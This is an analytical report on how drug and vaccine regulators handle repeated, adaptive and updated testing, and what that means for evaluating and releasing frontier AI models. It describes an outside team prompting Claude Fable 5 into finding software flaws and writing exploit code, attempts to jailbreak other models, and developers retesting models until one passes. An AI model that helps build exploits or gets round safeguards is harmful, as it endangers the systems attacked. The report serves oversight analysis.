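Platform trials save time in another way, by testing several treatments under one plan. Four separate trials with 1,000 treated patients and 1,000 controls each would need 8,000 people, while a platform trial of the same four treatments with a shared control group of 1,000 would need 5,000. Researchers can also drop a treatment that fails and add a new one without enlisting new hospitals or setting up new forms and committees.

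RECOVERY, the British trial that later found no survival benefit from convalescent plasma, was a platform trial. Researchers at the University of Oxford enrolled the first patient on 19 March 2020. They used short forms and one main outcome, death within 28 days, to keep the trial simple enough for overstretched hospitals. A computer randomly assigned each patient to usual care alone or to usual care plus one of several drugs, with twice as many people in the usual-care group as in any one drug group. Patients and doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting, which matters less for an outcome like death than for one like pain.

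An independent committee reviewed the results regularly and would alert the researchers only if the evidence was strong enough to change treatment around the world. The researchers, who did not see results by group, decided that about 2,000 patients on dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, would be enough to detect a worthwhile benefit. They stopped enrolling patients in that group on 8 June, after it had passed the target.

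| Drug | Patients on drug | Patients on usual care | Deaths within 28 days, drug | Deaths within 28 days, usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dexamethasone | 2,104 | 4,321 | 22.9% | 25.7% |
| Hydroxychloroquine | 1,561 | 3,155 | 27.0% | 25.0% |

The researchers announced the dexamethasone result on 16 June, 89 days after the first patient joined. Patients on ventilators benefited most: 29.3 percent died with the drug and 41.4 percent without it. The drug saved about one life for every eight ventilated patients treated. Patients who did not need oxygen did not benefit and may have done slightly worse.

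The researchers had not originally planned to adjust for age, but they decided to after noticing that patients on dexamethasone happened to be about a year older on average. With the adjustment, the drug cut the death rate by 17 percent, a result that chance would produce less than once in 1,000 trials, compared with roughly once in 80 for the unadjusted difference in the table. The adjustment was sensible because age strongly affects the risk of dying from Covid-19, and the effect in ventilated patients was too large to depend on it. Still, a regulator would have had less to worry about if the original plan had included the adjustment.

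The researchers stopped enrolling patients for hydroxychloroquine on 5 June, after the committee advised them to look at the data. Patients given the drug had a slightly higher death rate, which could have been due to chance, but the trial was large enough to rule out a substantial benefit. The FDA revoked the drug's emergency authorization ten days later. In under three months, the same hospitals had reached opposite answers about two drugs, mostly using the same control patients.

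Testing many treatments creates more chances for error. If ten useless drugs each have a 2.5 percent chance of looking helpful, the chance that at least one does is as high as 22 percent. A shared control group also links the errors, because unusually poor outcomes among the controls make every drug look better. RECOVERY treated each drug as a separate question and did not divide a single allowed error rate among them. That is defensible, since doctors would have asked the same questions in separate trials, but it is a reason to want stronger evidence than the usual 5 percent level requires.

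### The current rules

The FDA issued its final guidance on adaptive trials on 29 November 2019, according to Pink Sheet's *Adaptive Clinical Trials*. ICH endorsed its draft for consultation in June 2025. Before a trial starts, ICH wants researchers to specify:

- how many interim analyses there will be and when
- what they may change, and the rule for deciding
- the statistical methods for the interim and main analyses
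- how they will keep interim results confidential.

ICH warns that ordinary statistical methods can more than double the false positive rate if researchers change a trial's size in response to the apparent effect. It also wants them to limit the number and complexity of the changes. A company should not use a complicated adaptive trial to skip the earlier trials that would have shown which doses to test.

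Confidentiality matters because people behave differently when they know the interim results. If they learn halfway through that a drug looks weak, patients may drop out and doctors may stop enrolling new ones. ICH therefore recommends that an independent committee, not the company, see the results by group. Even an announced change to the trial can reveal the interim result. If researchers enlarge a trial according to a known formula, anyone who learns the new size can calculate the result, so ICH suggests telling hospitals only that enrolment has not reached its target.

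*EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that companies generally liked the draft but objected to having to justify an adaptive design more than an ordinary one. Their complaint has some merit for a trial with a single planned early look, which ICH itself thinks may add very little uncertainty, but less for a trial that changes several things at once.

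The draft is not yet binding. The American version, the FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), is labeled "Not for implementation". At its June 2026 meeting, ICH finalized only one guideline, an annex on good clinical practice, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*. The FDA has separate draft guidance on master protocols, the plans that platform trials use. A 2026 revision added a section on trials of one drug in several diseases, according to RAPS's *FDA revises master protocol guidance with new section on basket trials*.

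### Trials that the FDA watches as they run

In April 2026 the FDA announced two trials that report results to it in real time. AstraZeneca is testing a treatment for mantle cell lymphoma, a blood cancer, and Amgen is running an early trial in a type of lung cancer. The FDA agreed with each company in advance on what to report, and by the time of the announcement it had already received data from AstraZeneca's trial. Normally hospitals send data to the company, which analyses it before sending it to the FDA, and development usually pauses between phases. The FDA hopes to shorten or remove these pauses, and eventually to run "continuous" trials.

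A regulator that watches a trial continuously has far more than five looks at the data. In *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development*, Tobolowsky and Valentine (2026), two lawyers who advise drug companies, warned of false positives and false negatives. They pointed out that FDA reviewers often run their own analyses of finished trials, and asked what would stop them from doing so while a trial was still running. They also asked how the FDA could discuss a worrying result with a company that was not supposed to know it. In their experience, raw data can mislead, and the time spent cleaning and discussing the data is often worthwhile.

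Both trials are at an early stage, where a false positive would usually lead to another trial rather than to a drug on sale. A false positive would be much more dangerous in phase 3, and the FDA wants real-time trials in every phase. Agreeing on the measures beforehand helps, but the FDA would also need to set in advance how strong a result must be before anyone acts on it.

The FDA also proposed a wider pilot of AI in early trials. *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (FDA, 2026) asked the public how to balance "rapid insights with rigorous evaluation", which suggests the agency had not yet decided. Almost 240 organisations and individuals replied, according to *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* (Al-Faruque, 2026). A biotechnology trade group asked whether "real-time" meant raw hospital records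 or data that a company had already checked. The Duke-Margolis Institute, a health policy centre, thought three to six months was short for such a pilot and cautioned that not every decision benefits from speed. The FDA planned to choose participants in August. In November, Schell wrote in *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup* that it "remains to be demonstrated" whether real-time reporting shortens development much.

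### Retesting AI models until they pass

AI developers can repeat a test far more easily than drug companies can. An evaluation for dangerous capabilities may take hours or days, and a developer can run it on many checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. The most important error in a safety test is a false pass, in which a dangerous model appears safe.

Suppose a model that should fail has a 10 percent chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent. If the developer may try five times and needs only one pass, the chance that the model passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. With ten tries, it is about 65 percent. To keep the overall chance at 10 percent over five tries, the chance of passing each test would have to be only about 2 percent.

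The result depends heavily on how the developer counts passes. The table assumes five independent tests, each wrong 10 percent of the time for both dangerous and safe models.

| Rule for release | Chance that a dangerous model passes | Chance that a safe model passes |
|---|---|---|
| At least one pass in five | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| At least four passes in five | 0.05% | 92% |
| Five passes in five | 0.001% | 59% |

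Repeated testing helps if every result counts. Requiring four passes out of five would stop almost every dangerous model and few safe ones. But a developer that chooses the rule after seeing the results can get a model approved after one pass and four failures. An outsider who hears only that the model passed cannot tell which rule applied.

An unchanged model will give similar answers when a developer reruns the same questions, so real tests are not independent and retesting adds less risk than the calculation suggests. Retesting can also add more risk than calculated if the developer trains the model on the questions it failed, because the model may then pass the test but remain just as dangerous in situations the questions did not cover.

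Companies have already used repeated attempts to improve their scores on a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. A company that tests many versions and publishes the best score will tend to overstate how good that version is, just as drug researchers do when they pick the best-looking dose halfway through a trial. The ranking measured popularity rather than safety, but picking the best safety score would overstate safety in the same way.

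A limit on attempts should not discourage developers from fixing dangerous models. If a developer substantially changes a model after it fails, it is reasonable to test the new version, preferably with questions the developer has not seen. The plan should define which changes justify a new test, so that a developer cannot get one by making a trivial change. It should also set the pass mark, the number of attempts and the point at which testing stops. The developer should report every attempt, including failures and abandoned runs.

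An outside evaluator could do the job of a trial's independent committee by keeping the questions secret and telling the developer as little as possible about the score. This is harder than in medicine because developers need some detail to fix faults. The evaluator could explain the failures on one set of questions and reserve another set for the final decision.

Some developers have fixed the timing of tests in advance, which is one part of such a plan. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the effort put into training, or after six months of further improvements. Google DeepMind's framework of the same year aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning. Neither document limited the number of retests or divided a total error rate among them, so a developer could keep to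 the schedule and still release the first version that happened to pass.

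## How do medical regulators test a product that keeps changing?

Flu vaccine makers change their product almost every year, and for most flu vaccines the FDA does not ask for a new clinical trial. By the time a trial had shown whether this year's version worked, the flu season would be over. The FDA relies on trials of earlier versions and checks what has changed. It took a similar approach to the Covid-19 boosters of August 2022, but that decision was much more controversial. It also lets makers of AI-based medical devices get some updates approved in advance.

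### A new flu vaccine every year

*An overview of the regulation of influenza vaccines in the United States* (Weir and Gruber, 2016) describes the annual cycle from inside the FDA. Each February the World Health Organization recommends virus strains for the next northern winter. The FDA's outside advisers make their own recommendation within a few weeks. Each manufacturer then applies to change its existing licence through a "strain change supplement", and the FDA typically approves the updated vaccines by the end of July.

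Manufacturing takes about six months, so companies usually start producing at least one strain before anyone has officially chosen it. The FDA runs laboratory tests to check that the virus each company is growing still matches the recommended strain, and it supplies standard materials for measuring the dose. Makers of vaccines that contain killed virus or purified protein do not have to supply new clinical data. The manufacturer of the live vaccine, which contains a weakened virus, must test the new strain in about 300 adults to confirm that it is weak enough, because a virus that is too strong is the main new danger that a change of strain could create.

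The FDA asks for more evidence for bigger changes. When companies added a fourth strain to their three-strain flu vaccines, they had to show in human trials that the new version was safe and did not weaken the immune response to the other three. Vaccines against flu subtypes that have not recently circulated in people, such as H5N1 bird flu, need trials because the usual dose is unlikely to be enough. The FDA wants companies to license a prototype vaccine against such a subtype before a pandemic, so they can later swap in the exact strain without starting again.

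In 2009 the FDA treated the swine flu vaccine as a strain change because the pandemic virus belonged to H1N1, a subtype already in seasonal vaccines. The FDA did not need trials to license the vaccine, though trials did confirm that the usual dose worked. Licensing without them saved little time because manufacturing was the slowest step, and most doses arrived after infections had peaked.

Evidence from earlier flu vaccines predicts a new version's safety better than how well it will work that winter. Weir and Gruber put effectiveness at about 60 percent when the vaccine matches the circulating viruses and substantially lower when it does not. Regulators accept this uncertainty because last year's vaccine would probably be an even worse match.

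In March 2026 the FDA still expected manufacturers to use strain change supplements for the coming season. The Alliance for Aging Research (2026), an advocacy group, worried about reports that the US health department might require placebo trials for annual updates. It argued that such trials would delay vaccines and expose volunteers to preventable harm without producing meaningful new data. The claim about data goes too far, since a trial could show how well that year's vaccine worked, although the results would come too late to help anyone choose it.

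### The boosters tested in mice

In early 2022 the omicron BA.1 variant of Covid-19 caused a huge wave of infections. Pfizer and Moderna developed boosters against it and tested them in people. By June, however, two related variants, BA.4 and BA.5, had replaced it, and the FDA asked for boosters against those instead. It authorized them on 31 August, before either company had results from people who had received them. Each booster contained mRNA for both the original spike protein and the new one.

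The FDA had to combine evidence from several vaccines, which its FDA news release of that day lists.

| Question | Evidence | Who or what received which vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Does this type of vaccine prevent illness? | Large trials and wide use | People, original vaccine |
| Does adding an omicron component improve the immune response? | Studies of about 600 people for each company | People, BA.1 booster or original vaccine |
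| Is the updated booster safe? | Studies of about 800 people (Moderna) and 600 (Pfizer), plus experience with the original | People, BA.1 booster or original vaccine |
| Does the BA.4/BA.5 version produce the intended response? | Laboratory animal studies | Mice, BA.4/BA.5 booster |

In Moderna's study, antibody levels against BA.1 were 1.75 times as high after the BA.1 booster as after another dose of the original vaccine, with a margin of error from 1.49 to 2.04 (*Safety and Immunogenicity of a Bivalent Omicron-Containing Booster Vaccine against COVID-19*). The mouse results looked much stronger. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, said they suggested that the new boosters might be about 20 times more protective against omicron than the original vaccine and five times more protective than the BA.1 version (NPR's *FDA expected to authorize new omicron-specific COVID boosters this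 week*).

Paul Offit, a vaccine specialist who advised the FDA, objected to being asked to trust mouse data. "I don't think that should ever be true," he said, according to Roll Call's *FDA greenlights new COVID-19 booster despite limited data* (2022). The FDA's advisers had voted in June to add an omicron component, but the agency did not consult them again before authorizing the boosters. The agency had also recently said that the first updated Covid-19 vaccines would need clinical trial data, according to Pink Sheet's *COVID Vaccine Strain Changes Could Be Made By US FDA*. FDA commissioner Robert Califf called the update a routine modification and compared it with the annual flu vaccine.

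Califf's comparison was reasonable for safety, because the companies made the new boosters by the same process as the old ones. It was weaker for effectiveness, because regulators had decades of experience with flu vaccine updates but none with Covid-19 vaccine updates. Regulators in Britain, the EU and several other places chose the BA.1 booster, which had human data but matched the circulating virus less well.

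Waiting for human results would have delayed the omicron boosters by a couple of months. Forecasters projected that starting in November instead of September would lead to 137,000 more hospitalizations and 9,700 more deaths in the United States, according to Science News' *What you need to know about the new omicron booster shots*. They had to assume that the boosters would work, and people could have had the original booster in the meantime. Pablo Sanchez, the only CDC adviser who voted against recommending the new boosters, expected them to be safe but did not want to set a precedent.

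Human data later mostly supported the FDA on antibodies. *Original SARS-CoV-2 monovalent and Omicron BA.4/BA.5 bivalent COVID-19 mRNA vaccines* found that 511 people who received Moderna's new booster had a stronger response to BA.4 and BA.5 than 376 who received the original, with no new safety concerns, though researchers had not assigned the groups at random. *Hybrid Immunity to SARS-CoV-2 from Infection and Vaccination* reported that in people over 55, antibodies against BA.4 and BA.5 rose 13-fold after Pfizer's new booster and 2.9-fold after the original. The rise was about 4.5 times as large with the new booster, well short of the 20 times that Marks had taken from the mouse data. The Hospitalist reported that two other studies found few differences between the old and new boosters, and Offit concluded in January 2023 that chasing variants "has not panned out".

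Protection against illness is harder to judge. *Effectiveness of Original Monovalent and Bivalent COVID‐19 Vaccines Against COVID‐19‐Associated Hospitalization* used data on about 7,000 American hospital patients. It estimated that, compared with no vaccination, the new boosters reduced hospitalization by 52 percent in the first three months and by only 13 percent in the next three. Protection against death or needing a ventilator fell less, from 61 to 50 percent. The study did not compare the new boosters with a fresh dose of the original, so it cannot show how much the change of strain helped.

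### From antibodies to protection

In immunobridging, researchers use the antibodies a vaccine produces to infer whether it will protect people. They measure antibodies in people who receive the new vaccine and in people who receive one that has already prevented illness in a trial. If the new vaccine produces at least as strong a response, within a margin set in advance, they infer that it will protect people about as well.

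The inference works only if the measured antibodies correlate with protection. *Approaches to demonstrating the effectiveness of filovirus vaccines* explains that they should also rise and fall with the other protective parts of the immune response. The two groups must also be comparable, because if more people in one group have already had Covid-19, their antibodies may be higher whichever vaccine they receive. The *Statement on alignment with ICMRA consensus on immunobridging*, from the Access Consortium of five national regulators, therefore asks companies to justify how they match people by factors such as age and previous infection. It also asks them to use standard reference samples, so that laboratories measure antibodies on the same scale.

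Another condition is that the old vaccine's trial result still applies. If the virus has changed so much that the old vaccine now protects people poorly, matching its antibody response is little evidence that a new vaccine works. Researchers also measured the response to the 2022 boosters after about a month, too early to show how far protection against hospitalization would fall by the sixth month.

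The 2022 decision also required regulators to extrapolate from mice to people. The antibody response was better in people, as it had been in mice, but the improvement seems to have been smaller than the mouse studies suggested. A regulator could reasonably use such evidence to choose between two versions of a familiar vaccine, but that evidence would be much too weak to support the first vaccine against a new disease.

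### Change control plans for medical AI

Medical AI can get worse even if its software doesn't change. Software that reads scans may make more mistakes when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating different patients. Retraining on recent scans can help, but until recently companies could have to apply for approval again if they did this. By the end of 2024, companies had filed 53,315 supplements for the 1,678 devices of all kinds that had gone through the FDA's strictest approval route, or about 32 each, according to figures in *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, 2025).

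In December 2022 Congress offered a way around this in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which added Section 515C to the main US drug and device law. A company can now submit a change control plan with its application. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make the changes it covers without applying again. The agency finalized its advice for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts:

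- **Planned modifications:** what the company intends to change and why, and whether the change will apply everywhere or only at certain hospitals.
- **Testing protocol:** how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it and tell users, including the scores a new version must reach.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

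Suppose a company sells software that looks for blood clots in the lungs on adults' chest scans, and its plan allows retraining with scans from new machines. The protocol might require each new version to find at least 95 percent of the clots in a test set kept separate from the training data, raise no more false alarms than the approved version, and do no worse for any major group of patients. The company can release a retrained version that meets all these limits, but must keep the old version if the new one finds only 93 percent of the clots.

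The company could not use this plan to make the software detect lung tumours as well. That would change the product's purpose, and its tests on clots would not show how many tumours it missed. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) explains that changes to the intended use and changes that bring new risks still need an ordinary review.

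The 2022 law also limits gradual drift. Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an older device. A company must compare its new device with the version of the older one that the FDA reviewed, not a version later changed under a plan.

There is still little evidence on how well these plans work. Carvalho counted 1,016 AI devices with FDA authorization by the end of 2024, and only 15 had a plan. González and colleagues cite a finding that just 2 percent of FDA-approved AI devices had reported an update with new data. Plans may encourage companies to update more often, but these figures don't show whether plans keep bad updates away from patients.

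### Britain's practice run

On 11 February 2026, the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, held a workshop where regulators, clinicians, companies and researchers discussed how change control plans might work for three real products. One was a tool that uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to summarize patients' records. The workshop produced expert opinions rather than test results, and the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* stresses that these opinions are not official policy.

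Participants thought that a plan could probably cover small changes to the tool's prompt, the standing instructions it gives the language model, but that switching to a different version of the underlying model would usually need a new assessment. Adding trusted medical documents for the model to consult fell somewhere in between. The number of lines of code a company changes is a poor guide to risk, because a company might replace the underlying model by editing one line, and every summary could then come out differently.

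They also worried that many small changes could add up. Suppose an AI developer skips a full test whenever a model's success rate on dangerous tasks is no more than two percentage points above the previous version's. Ten updates could raise the rate from 10 to 30 percent without a full test. At OpenAI's recent pace of about one release every 40 days, that would take 13 months. If the developer compared every update with the last fully tested version, the second two-point rise would trigger a full test.

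The participants wanted plans to define when a company must go back to an earlier version, and thought the plans should not cover changes that nobody can monitor. Human checks may not be enough, because doctors who have used a summarizing tool for months without trouble may read its output less carefully. They could then be more likely to miss an error introduced by an update than one that appeared on the first day.

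### Which frontier model updates could follow a plan?

A similar plan could cover some updates to frontier models. The table gives a rough division based on what each change can affect.

| Change | Could a plan cover it? | What the developer should retest |
|---|---|---|
| New safety filter | Usually | Whether people can get around the filter, and whether it blocks harmless requests |
| Further training | Only if it is limited and the new version stays within agreed scores | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards |
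| Added tools | If earlier tests included equivalent tools | The model with the tools switched on |
| Newly trained model | No | Everything |

Safety filter updates are the best candidates for shorter testing. If the filter works separately from the model, by checking requests and answers, updating it doesn't change the model's own abilities. Earlier tests of the model without safeguards then still apply, and the developer can concentrate on testing the filter. Speed is especially useful here because a developer that discovers a way around its safeguards should not have to wait weeks to fix it. Loosening a filter deserves more caution, since it may expose an ability that the old filter blocked.

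Further training is harder to contain. Training a model to write better software may also make it better at finding security flaws. A plan could allow the training if the developer reran its dangerous capability evaluations and stopped at agreed limits, much as the maker of the clot software would. But the developer would have to test for more than the improvement it wanted.

Tools can make a model more dangerous without changing the model. A model that can only describe a cyberattack poses less risk than one that can run programs and correct its mistakes. A developer could prepare for this by testing a model with more tools than it plans to offer at first, and could then add those tools without repeating every test.

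A newly trained model should get a full test even if it has almost the same name as the old one. The MHRA participants reached a similar view about medical products in which only the model is replaced.

### Europe's rules for updated models

The EU has rules for some of these cases in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission released on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced models. Before releasing one, a company following the Code must assess whether the model could cause large-scale harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons, and explain in a report to the EU's AI Office why the risk is acceptable.

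The company must update the report if something seriously undermines that explanation. The Code's examples include further training, access to new tools and letting the model use more computing power to answer. If the company changed the model deliberately, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change, but it can reuse any part of the old assessment that is still appropriate. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one is due within a month.

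Companies can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. To qualify for a given risk, the new model must meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the model to cause harm.
- Its scores on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities are no higher than the older model's, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
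- The company knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

The company may then skip outside evaluation for that risk. This could save a lot of time, because at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations under the Code. That is about 28 calendar days, or 70 percent of OpenAI's average gap between releases. The exemption would suit a smaller, cheaper version of a tested model, but rarely a new flagship, because companies build flagships to score higher.

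The older model must have been through a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out. The first option seems to prevent a company from approving a long chain of models by comparing each with the one before. The second is looser, since a model from early 2025 can serve as the standard without an assessment under the Code, but it will matter less over time because few new frontier models will score as low as that. If the older model turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another comparison or complete the assessment it skipped, which is a long time for a model already in public use.

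The Code also gives the company more discretion than an FDA change control plan does. The FDA approves the permitted changes and the pass marks in advance. Under the Code, the company decides whether a change is material or whether a model is similarly safe, and the AI Office may see the reasoning only when the model is released. The company can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it is acting in good faith and sends a shorter version first.

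Developers' own rules have tended to use simpler triggers for testing, such as the compute and time thresholds in the 2024 policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An outsider with access to the company's records could check these thresholds more easily than a judgement that a change is "material". But giving a model a new tool adds no training compute, so the model could become more dangerous well before the next test was due. A sensible rule would require a test whenever a model reached a threshold or changed materially.

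### When old results still apply

A regulator can reuse an old test result if it knows what has changed and has good reason to think the change does not affect what the test measured. Flu vaccine makers can meet this condition because they replace the strain and keep the rest of the process. AI developers can often meet it when they change a separate filter, but seldom when they train the model further, because training can alter abilities they were not trying to change.

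A quick test can help if its results reliably predict the outcome that matters. Researchers could use antibody levels to judge new Covid-19 vaccines because earlier trials had measured both antibodies and illness. The EU's quick tests serve a similar purpose for AI models, but no comparable trial has shown how their scores relate to real attacks. An unchanged score is therefore weaker evidence than an unchanged antibody level.

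AI developers can also rerun automated tests easily, so they have less need than vaccine makers to rely on old results. It makes sense for them to rerun the fast tests every time and carry over results from slow ones, such as those in which experts spend weeks trying to misuse a model.

Bad test results should carry over to a model's next version more readily than good ones, because the new version may have learned to do something dangerous that the old one couldn't. If a model can help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, its developer should assume that the next version can too until a test shows otherwise.

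## Which AI release practices already resemble these pathways?

In June 2026 the US government forced an AI model off the market three days after its release. Two weeks later, another company limited its newest model to about 20 customers at the government's request. The White House denies that it grants permission for releases, but the leading American developers now give government testers early access to their best models, and some let outside evaluators work in their offices. Drug regulators use similar practices, but under published rules that companies must obey.

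### Thirty days of government access

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

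- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- help choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Another clause provides that nothing in that part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The administration would have needed a statute to impose one anyway, according to Just Security.

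The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, which may be well before release to the public. Many reports wrongly count them back from public release, including Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) and a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the timing correctly. If a developer gave the government a full 30 days and then gave early users 13 days, as Google did with its Gemini 4 models, officials would have the model 43 days before the public. Under the mistaken reading, officials would have it only 30 days before the public, and early users would also have it for the last 13 of those days.

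Thirty days is also a maximum. A developer that gave the government a single day would still be within the terms of the order.

The closest medical equivalent is the FDA's 30-day check before a drug's first human trial, which also comes before a small group receives the product. But that check is compulsory, and the FDA can block the trial, a power the order does not give government testers over an AI model.

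The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The criteria look narrow, since the order covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The order also provided no new funding.

The order does not mention CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. Ilona Cohen, a former Obama administration lawyer, told Axios that the office's absence was "hard to ignore". CAISI nevertheless tested both models that the government restricted that month.

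### Fable 5, suspended after three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave the less restricted version, Mythos 5, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the preceding weeks. They had not found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

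At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The directive did not specify the security concern. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

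Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models and named eight that could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been on sale since the previous October.

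Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. But if its tests were right, the suspension gave little protection against this technique, because an attacker could have used another model. The government may not have known that on 12 June. A short pause to find out would have been defensible, but the suspension lasted more than two weeks.

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported that the government lifted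 the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

The closest medical case is the ten-day pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccinations, when the FDA and the CDC told the public about the clots they were investigating. Anthropic, by contrast, received a letter without details and, at first, only spoken evidence. Other developers could not tell from this which flaws would get their own models suspended.

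The suspension did work better than a vaccine pause in one respect, because Anthropic could cut off every existing user the same day.

Lawyers have questioned whether the government had the authority. It had never used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model, according to HSF Kramer. An essay in the Harvard Law Review described the export regulations as a strained fit, partly because the administration had scrapped a rule that would have covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the directive a "standardless export letter". Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over its loss of access.

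Anthropic did not object to the idea of a government veto. It wanted one based on a law, with a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it also began to draft a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
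- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily other people could find it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. An agreed scale would have given the government and the company something specific to argue about in June. But outsiders need to check any scale written by developers, who benefit if most jailbreaks count as minor.

### GPT-5.6, released in two steps

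The government intervened before OpenAI launched its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to release it first to a small group of approved partners. This was the government's first such request to an American AI company before a launch.

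The limited preview began the next day. Accounts differ on how much the government controlled it. Axios reported that officials had approved the roughly 20 companies taking part, while OpenAI, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. OpenAI said it did not want the arrangement to become "the long-term default" because it kept the model from users who needed it, including people who defend computer systems.

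CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the company had a green light, and OpenAI announced a launch date. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

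It is hard to tell what the 13 days achieved. OpenAI had already tested GPT-5.6 on attacking the Chromium and Firefox browsers, and the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. The company had also used over 700,000 hours of computing time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. It hoped the preview would show whether the safeguards got in the way of ordinary work, which real customers can test.

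Twenty trusted companies can reveal much less about misuse, because they have little reason to misuse the model. A vaccine trial has the same problem if hardly any participants are exposed to the virus. A preview without a serious incident is therefore weak evidence that the general release will be safe, unless testers spend the preview attacking the model, as OpenAI's outside testers were due to do.

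The GPT-5.6 preview resembled an emergency use authorization that limits who may receive a product. The FDA told vaccine makers in advance what evidence it wanted, and it published a memo explaining its decision on Pfizer's vaccine. The government did not announce what result would have prolonged the GPT-5.6 preview. The White House maintains that the government gave no permission, which would mean there was no decision to explain.

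Critics from different camps consider this de facto licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had really created involuntary preapproval. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* made a similar case, noting that the government had suspended Fable 5 less than two weeks before it approached OpenAI, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to agree.

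The White House is right that no rule obliged OpenAI to wait, but a request is harder to refuse when the agency behind it can shut down a product in 90 minutes, or when a company has just seen that happen to a competitor. Drug companies face less ambiguity because they know which FDA advice is binding.

### A framework the public cannot read

A White House official told Axios that the agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that the White House had then presented the final version to companies without letting them copy or photograph it, so they have had to rely partly on memory. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions*.

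Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings and spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. Officials from several agencies would review each model, keep it in a high-security environment, and log everyone who used it. One source told Axios in September that the government was in effect relying on companies to recognize when they had made a frontier model.

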